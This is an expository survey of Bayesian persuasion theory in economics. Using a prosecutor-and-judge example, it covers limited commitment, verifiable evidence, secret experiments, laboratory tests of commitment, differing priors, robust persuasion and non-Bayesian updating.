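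The prosecutor would neither gain nor lose by cheating, so the judge has to trust him to keep his word. He would have a reason to keep it if he even slightly preferred convicting the guilty. Lin and Liu give a similar example of a school that gets a payoff of 2 for placing an able student in a job and 1 for placing a weak one. Of its 100 students, 30 are able, and employers hire anyone whose chance of being able is at least 0.5. The school does best to pass the 30 able students and 30 of the weak ones, for a total payoff of 90. If it passed 60 weak students instead, it would get only 60.

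Lin and Liu show that a used-car seller in the same position has no credible signal that leads to a sale. She gets 2 from selling any car, 1 from keeping a good one and 0 from keeping a bad one. She has 100 cars, 30 of them good. If she passes the 30 good cars and 30 bad ones, and all 60 sell, she gets 120. But she would get 150 by passing 60 bad cars and keeping all the good ones, and buyers would still see 60 passes.

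### What an informed prosecutor can prove

An informed prosecutor who cannot lie gets 30 convictions when he can prove only guilt or innocence. In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, Titova and Zhang (2025) studied senders who know the state, care only about the receiver's action and can make any true statement about the state, however vague. They proved that such a sender can get his full-commitment payoff if and only if some optimal signal under commitment leads to a single, certain action in each state and gives him at least as much in every state as he would get by proving what the state is.

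Blood typing fails the first condition because an innocent defendant is convicted with probability 3/7, whereas a prosecutor who knew the defendant was innocent would always make whichever statement led to conviction.

The problem disappears if blood type is part of the state. There are then 30 guilty defendants, 30 innocent ones whose blood matches and 40 innocent ones whose blood doesn't. The prosecutor can truthfully state that the blood of the 60 defendants in the first two groups matches, and the judge is willing to convict them all. But the prosecutor has to hold back any proof of guilt. If he always showed it, a match on its own would mean that the defendant was innocent, and he would again get only 30 convictions.

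Titova and Zhang show that a signal meeting both conditions always exists when the receiver has two actions, the state is continuous, and no single value of the state has positive probability. With finitely many states, the sender can still get close to his full-commitment payoff if each state is unlikely enough.

### Secret tests

Arieli and Stewart kept only the requirement that results be verifiable. Their sender starts out uninformed, privately runs as many experiments as he can, and shows whichever results he likes. The receiver doesn't know how many experiments the sender could run.

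In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a buyer adopts it if she believes the probability that it is good is at least 3/4. With full commitment, the seller persuades her with probability 2/3. Suppose instead that he can always run one trial, and after each trial has an even chance of being able to run another. He repeats a trial that a good product always passes and a bad one passes with probability 1/5, and he shows the buyer a single pass if he gets any. If she knew he had run only one trial, a pass would raise her belief to 5/6, but she discounts it because he may have hidden failures. A bad product gets at least one pass with probability 1/3, so seeing a pass raises her belief to exactly 3/4, and he again persuades her with probability 2/3.

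The prosecutor could do the same by choosing a test that matches 3 in 11 innocent people instead of 3 in 7, and repeating it as often as he can.

Arieli and Stewart prove that the sender can get his full-commitment payoff in some equilibrium if he can run at least one experiment and the receiver has a "punishing" action. Such an action is best for her at some belief, and in every state the sender likes it no better than any action his best signal would produce. It deters him from showing evidence that she didn't expect. If his preferences don't depend on the state, his least favorite action always qualifies, so the judge can punish the prosecutor by acquitting.

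The weak point is what the receiver may believe after seeing unexpected evidence. Arieli and Stewart's main theorem allows her any belief in that case, so a judge could acquit after seeing unexpected but conclusive proof of guilt. Dai and colleagues rule this out by requiring her to give no weight to any state that the evidence excludes. In their model, the sender runs one public experiment and then as many secret ones as he can, and only he knows the maximum. They found that the sender gets less than his full-commitment payoff in every equilibrium if the receiver is uncertain enough about that maximum and the sender would sometimes gain by proving what the true state is after his best public experiment.

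When only two verdicts are possible, the prosecutor does not have this problem. A blood-type match is already enough for a conviction, so he gains nothing from further proof of guilt, and in some equilibrium he still gets 60 convictions per hundred defendants. Now suppose the judge can also convict on a graver charge, which she does when her posterior probability of guilt is at least 0.9, and the prosecutor values this conviction at 1.2 instead of 1. Blood typing is still his best signal under full commitment and gives him a payoff of 60 per hundred defendants. But after a match he would now like to run a secret DNA test and show the result only if it proves guilt. A judge who suspects this will find a match without a DNA result less convincing. If the prosecutor is equally likely to be able to run one secret test or none, his highest equilibrium payoff is 52.5 by Dai and colleagues' formula,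 compared with 36 from revealing everything.

The sender avoids this difficulty if the receiver knows exactly how many secret experiments he can run. He can run that many uninformative experiments and show her all the results, which proves that he is hiding nothing.

The two papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Arieli and Stewart also analyze receivers who cannot hold beliefs that the evidence excludes, and for senders with state-independent preferences they reach the same condition as Dai and colleagues. Both papers describe the sender's best equilibrium, which he may not get. Dai and colleagues show that if the receiver cannot rule out any number of secret experiments, there is also an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything. The prosecutor in the original example would then get only 30 convictions.

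Arieli and Stewart, citing earlier work on repeated persuasion, note that a sender who can fake results may still get close to his full-commitment payoff if he has a reputation to protect.

### Commitment in the laboratory

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested whether people use commitment as the theory predicts. They recruited 384 New York University undergraduates and assigned each to be a sender or a receiver for 25 rounds, with new partners each round. A computer drew a ball from an urn containing one red and two blue balls. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the color correctly, and the sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red. This is the prosecutor's problem with a prior of 1/3 instead of 0.3.

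The sender first announced how likely he was to send each message ("red", "blue" or blank) for each color of the ball. In some treatments he then saw the ball and could revise his choice, and the receiver saw the announced rule but not the revision. Her message came from the announced rule with probability ρ, which was 0.2, 0.8 or 1, and otherwise from the revision. The experimenters ran two treatments for each value of ρ, one in which the sender could lie about the color and one in which he could only withhold it.

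They measured informativeness as the correlation between the ball's color and the guess that a perfect Bayesian would make from the sender's messages. It is 0 if the messages are useless and 1 if they always reveal the color. In the working-paper version, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019) reported these averages for the last ten rounds:

| ρ | Could lie: predicted | Could lie: observed | Could only withhold: predicted | Could only withhold: observed |
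|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

As predicted, commitment made senders who could lie more informative and senders who could only withhold information less informative. When ρ was 0.8 and senders could lie, the informativeness of their rules was 0.43 when announced and fell to 0.02 once they saw the ball and revised. Receivers also gave much more attention to the announced rule when ρ was 1 than when it was 0.2.

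The sizes of the effects were further from the theory's predictions. With full commitment, a ban on lying should not change how informative the sender's messages are. A sender who can lie does best to say "red" for every red ball and half the blue ones, and a sender who cannot lie can convey the same information by sending the blank message for those balls. In the experiment, the ban raised informativeness from 0.34 to 0.77.

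In their 2022 *Econometrica* article, Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to "commitment blindness", in which some senders with commitment behave as if they had none. If such a sender can lie, he says "red" whatever the color, and the receiver learns nothing. If he cannot lie, he proves the ball is red whenever it is, so she always learns the color. He never thinks of hiding good news to make silence persuasive. A dislike of lying would not explain the gap, because it would make senders who could lie more informative than predicted, but they were less informative. Receivers made mistakes too, but the measure excludes them because it uses the guesses a hypothetical Bayesian would make.

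A later experiment by Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, tested senders who already had the evidence and chose which pieces to show, so it is closer to Milgrom's model than to the prosecutor's choice of a test. The senders' behavior matched the main qualitative predictions of disclosure theory.

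## What if the two sides start from different beliefs, or the receiver misreads evidence?

So far, the prosecutor and the judge have agreed that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. Because they start from the same belief and see the same result, they end up with the same belief. The prosecutor can therefore use one distribution of posteriors to work out what the judge will do and how often. He cannot expect to shift her average belief, because her average posterior must equal the prior they share.

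Now suppose the judge's prior is still 0.3 but the prosecutor's is 0.6. Each knows the other's prior but keeps their own. They still agree that blood typing matches every guilty defendant and 3 in 7 innocent ones.

Blood typing remains the prosecutor's best test. Whether the judge convicts after a match depends on her prior, so 3/7 is still the largest share of innocent defendants he can include among the matches. But he now expects a conviction with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 3/7, or about 77 percent, while the judge expects one with probability 60 percent. Her belief will be 0.5 after a match and 0 otherwise, so he expects it to average about 0.39 and she expects 0.3.

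In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) proved that, with two states, each side expects a more informative test to bring the other's average belief closer to its own prior. The prosecutor expects a DNA test to raise the judge's average belief to 0.6, his own prior. He still prefers blood typing, because he expects the DNA test to lead to conviction only 60 percent of the time.

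### Translating beliefs

The general theory of persuasion under open disagreement comes from Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*. They assume that both sides give every state some probability and agree on how likely each result is in each state. The sender's posterior then determines the receiver's, whatever the signal was:

q_R(ω) = q_S(ω) r(ω) / Σ_ω′ q_S(ω′) r(ω′), where r(ω) = p_R(ω) / p_S(ω)

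Here p_S and p_R are the sender's and receiver's priors, and q_S and q_R are their posteriors. The ratio r = p_R/p_S is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 for guilt and 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 for innocence. After a match, the prosecutor's posterior for guilt is 7/9. The products 7/9 × 0.5 and 2/9 × 1.75 are equal, so the judge's posterior for guilt is 0.5.

Concavification still works because the sender can plot his payoff against his own belief alone. The prosecutor's graph now steps up at 7/9, his belief when the judge's belief is 0.5. The line from the origin to the top of that step reaches a height of 0.6/(7/9), or about 0.77, at his prior of 0.6.

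Alonso and Câmara also show that a disagreement about priors is equivalent to a change in the sender's stakes. The prosecutor acts as if he shared the judge's prior but valued convicting a guilty defendant at 0.6/0.3 = 2 and an innocent one at 0.4/0.7 = 4/7. With 30 guilty and 30 innocent defendants convicted, the total value to him is again about 77. The actual number of convictions depends on whose prior is right, and Alonso and Câmara take no position on that. If the judge is right that 30 percent of defendants are guilty, the prosecutor gets 60 convictions.

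### When disagreement alone makes persuasion pay

The prosecutor would gain from blood typing even if he thought guilt less likely than the judge does, because his payoff is a step function of the judge's belief. If his prior probability of guilt were 0.1, he would still expect convictions in about 49 percent of cases. To isolate the effect of disagreement, Alonso and Câmara studied problems in which a sender who shares the receiver's prior may gain nothing.

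In their main example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project and can design a pilot study of it. The project's benefit to the bureaucrat's agency is 1, 1.5 or 2, and her effort equals the benefit she expects. The politician gives these values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, and the bureaucrat gives them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. The bureaucrat expects a benefit of 1.7, and the politician expects 1.1. If they shared a prior, no pilot could change the effort he expects. Since she is more optimistic than he is, a fully revealing pilot looks harmful to him because he would expect it to lower her effort from 1.7 to 1.1.

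His best pilot reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, her effort falls to 1.5. If it isn't, she considers a benefit of 2 five times as likely as a benefit of 1, and her effort rises to 1.83. He gives the second result a probability of 0.90, while she gives it 0.60. He therefore expects her effort to average 1.8, while she expects 1.7, the same as with no pilot.

The pilot works because it pools the lowest benefit with the highest. The politician expects a benefit of 1, so he thinks the pooled result is likely, and the bureaucrat works hard when she sees it because she expects a benefit of 2.

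Alonso and Câmara prove that the sender gains from persuasion for almost every pair of priors under these conditions:

- There are at least three states.
- The receiver's action depends on her beliefs only through the expected value of the state, or of some other quantity that varies with it, and changes smoothly with that value.
- The sender's payoff is a smooth function of her action.
- For almost every prior the receiver might have, a small change in her action would affect the sender's payoff in at least one state.

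The sender's and receiver's interests can even be directly opposed. Exceptions are rare because of what they require of the ratio of the politician's prior to the bureaucrat's at each benefit. Here the three ratios are 8.5, 0.25 and 0.1. The politician has no useful pilot only if the ratios, plotted against the benefit, are all equal, which means a common prior, or lie exactly on a downward-sloping straight line. Three points rarely line up, and a tiny change in one prior is enough to move them off the line. The theorem needs a third state because two points always lie on a line. If the sender's payoff depends on the state, each ratio is first multiplied by how much he would gain in that state from a slightly higher action.

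The theorem establishes that a gain exists, but it could be very small. In some two-state problems, no disagreement helps the sender. Suppose the receiver matches her action to the state, while the sender wants a low action when the state is high and a high action when it is low. If his ideal action in the high state is at or below the value of the low state, and his ideal action in the low state is at or above the value of the high state, any news moves her in the direction he dislikes, whatever their priors.

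### A judge with her own evidence

The judge may also know something that the prosecutor does not. Kamenica and Gentzkow extend their model to a receiver with private information, using the same method as for an unknown threshold. The sender maximizes his average payoff over everything the receiver might know. He can still graph that average against the belief that his signal alone would justify, because the chance of each action depends only on that belief.

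Suppose the judge has privately heard an eyewitness who identifies 80 percent of guilty defendants and 20 percent of innocent ones. If the prosecutor orders no test, the judge convicts the 38 defendants in a hundred whom the witness identifies. Blood typing would now reduce convictions to 30, because the judge would acquit half of the defendants who match.

The prosecutor's best test instead splits the defendants into two groups. About 17 face evidence that would by itself put the probability of guilt at 0.8, and the judge convicts them even if the witness does not identify them. The other 83 face evidence that would by itself put it at 0.2, and she convicts only the roughly 27 whom the witness identifies. In total, she convicts about 43. The test proves nobody innocent, so the judge is no longer certain when she acquits.

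A prosecutor who has no idea what else the judge might learn could plan for the worst. *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (Kitano and Yanagita, 2026), which builds on a model by Dworczak and Pavan, gives axioms for a sender who evaluates each signal by the most damaging extra information that might leak. If the whole truth might always leak, the prosecutor can do no better than to reveal it himself. After blood typing, for example, a leak that proved one matching defendant guilty would leave 29 guilty people among the other 59. The judge would acquit all 59, and convictions would fall from 60 to 1, whereas a DNA test guarantees 30 convictions.

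### Unknown priors and preferences

Kosterina (2017), in *Persuasion with Unknown Beliefs*, applied the same caution to the receiver's prior. A drug company knows only that a regulator gives a probability of at least β to a drug's safety being α or more. The company maximizes its expected payoff under the least favorable prior that fits this description. If she approves drugs whose expected safety is at least a\*, which is below α, the company's best signal recommends approval of a drug with safety ω below a\* with probability

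min { β(α − a\*) / ((1 − β)(a\* − ω)), 1 }

With β = 0.5, α = 0.6 and a\* = 0.5, this probability is 1 for a drug with a safety of 0.4, one half for 0.3 and one quarter for 0.1. If the company knew her prior, it would recommend every drug above some cut-off and none below. When it doesn't know her prior, a cut-off of 0.35 could fail, because she might believe that half of all drugs have a safety of exactly 0.35 and the rest 0.6. The average safety of recommended drugs would then be 0.475, which is below a\*, so she would ignore the recommendation. The company avoids this by recommending worse drugs less often, which gives even the least safe drug some chance of approval.

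In Rosenthal's *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), the judge knows the share of defendants who are guilty, but the prosecutor knows only that her court convicts 40 percent of them. If earlier prosecutors sought as many convictions as possible, half of the people convicted were guilty and everyone acquitted was innocent, so 20 percent of defendants are guilty. If they sought as many acquittals as possible, everyone convicted was guilty and so were half of those acquitted, so 70 percent of defendants are guilty.

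The prosecutor maximizes his payoff under the worst prior in this range, which is 0.2. He chooses a test that matches every guilty defendant and a quarter of the innocent ones, which guarantees him 40 convictions per hundred. If the true share is 0.3, he gets 47.5, but he could have gotten 60 if he had known the share. Rosenthal shows that this approach is harder with two actions and more than two states, because no single prior is the worst for every signal. The sender then cannot guarantee even the success rate in the past data.

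The sender may know the prior but be slightly unsure of the receiver's preferences. In *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026) assumed that he knows each of her payoffs only to within a small interval. They considered a sender who maximizes his worst-case payoff and one who minimizes his maximum regret, which is the gap between his payoff and what he could have got had he known her preferences. For all but a negligible set of receiver preferences, both senders get close to the payoff in the standard model when the intervals are small enough.

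The judge example is robust in this way. If the prosecutor knows each of the judge's payoffs to within 0.01, her threshold for convicting is at most 0.51, so he again loses only about one conviction per hundred defendants.

Some of the exceptions are plausible. Gradwohl and colleagues describe a job candidate who is equally likely to be qualified or not, and a recruiter who is indifferent between offering a qualified candidate a short contract and a long one. The candidate values a long contract at 1 and a short one at 0.1. Her expected payoff is 0.5 if the recruiter breaks the tie in her favor, but below 0.1 if he has the slightest preference for short contracts. How small the uncertainty must be also varies from problem to problem.

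### Errors in updating

So far, the receiver has applied Bayes' rule perfectly, which real people often fail to do. In *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, de Clippel and Zhang (2020) showed that a rational sender can still account for any error that turns each correct posterior μ into a predictable wrong one, D(μ), regardless of which signal produced it. The sender replaces v̂(μ) with his payoff when the receiver acts on D(μ), then finds the concave closure as before. If his payoff depends on the state, he still weights the states by the correct posterior.

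An updating rule has this property if, for a given prior, the receiver's new belief depends only on the relative likelihoods of the result in the different states. Many common errors have it, including neglecting base rates and moving too little from the prior. Updating from a different prior than the sender's also has it, since the translation formula above is one example of D.

Correlation neglect does not qualify, because the prosecutor can't predict the judge's belief from the correct posterior alone. Her belief also depends on how many copies of the evidence he sends. Suppose she receives the same blood match in two reports and treats them as independent. The correct posterior is still 0.5, but hers is 0.7.

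If a judge moves only three quarters of the way from her prior of 0.3 to the correct posterior μ, her belief is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75μ. This reaches 0.5, the level at which she convicts, when μ is about 0.57. The prosecutor can therefore win convictions in only 0.3/0.57, or about 53 percent, of cases. If she moved less than two sevenths of the way, even a conclusive DNA match would not persuade her to convict.

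The same calculation for other judges, with the prosecutor using his best single test against each, gives these results per hundred defendants:

| How the judge updates | Correct posterior needed | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 0.50 | 60 | 70 |
| Half as far as she should | 0.70 | 43 | 87 |
| Three quarters as far | 0.57 | 53 | 77 |
| One and a half times as far | 0.43 | 69 | 61 |
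| Uses the square root of the prior odds | 0.40 | 76 | 54 |

The judge in the last row neglects base rates, treating prior odds of 3 to 7 as if they were about 2 to 3. Like the judge who overreacts, she gets fewer verdicts right than the 70 she would get with no evidence. A judge who is slow to change her mind does better than a rational one, because the prosecutor has to give her a more accurate test. De Clippel and Zhang found similarly that a customer biased against a product may make better purchases on average because of that bias.

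A rational receiver is not always better or always worse for the sender than one who misreads evidence. De Clippel and Zhang prove that if two different updating rules both have the property above, and each assigns different beliefs to different correct posteriors, neither rule is better for the sender in every problem. Some errors also require the sender to use more complicated signals. With three or more states, a receiver might convict after either of two results but acquit if the sender merged them into one.

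### Evidence in several steps

A rational receiver ends up with the same belief whether she gets evidence all at once or in pieces. Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, showed that splitting the evidence can change the final belief of a receiver who, after each piece, moves only part of the way to the belief a rational receiver would hold and treats the result as her new prior. In two-action problems like the prosecutor's, the sender gains from using several tests on such a receiver, provided some belief short of certainty would persuade her.

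A judge who moves only three quarters of the way from her prior to the Bayesian posterior still gives guilt a probability of 0.075 after a non-match, although the defendant is certainly innocent. The prosecutor can then order a second test that would match any guilty person and about 4.5 percent of innocent ones. The judge convicts after a match, which adds about 2 convictions per 100 defendants to the original 53, all of innocent people.

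*Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Kobayashi, 2025) gives an example with the same judge and prior in which splitting the evidence hurts the prosecutor when the judge moves her belief half as far as she should, and helps him when she moves it one and a half times as far. This appears to be the opposite of what Azrieli and Das found, but the prosecutor has less freedom in Kobayashi's example. The first test is fixed so that its results lie halfway between the prior and the posteriors of the best single test, whereas Azrieli and Das let the prosecutor choose every test and stop once he has persuaded the judge.

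Kobayashi proves that the sender gains from splitting the evidence into two steps if the receiver neglects base rates, and loses if she gives them too much weight. How strongly she reacts to the new evidence makes no difference. Splitting has no effect if her updating rule leads to the same belief whether she processes the evidence together or separately.

The gain also depends on when the judge makes her error. Azrieli and Das note that the prosecutor would gain nothing from a second test if the slow-moving judge combined all the evidence correctly and only then moved three quarters of the way.
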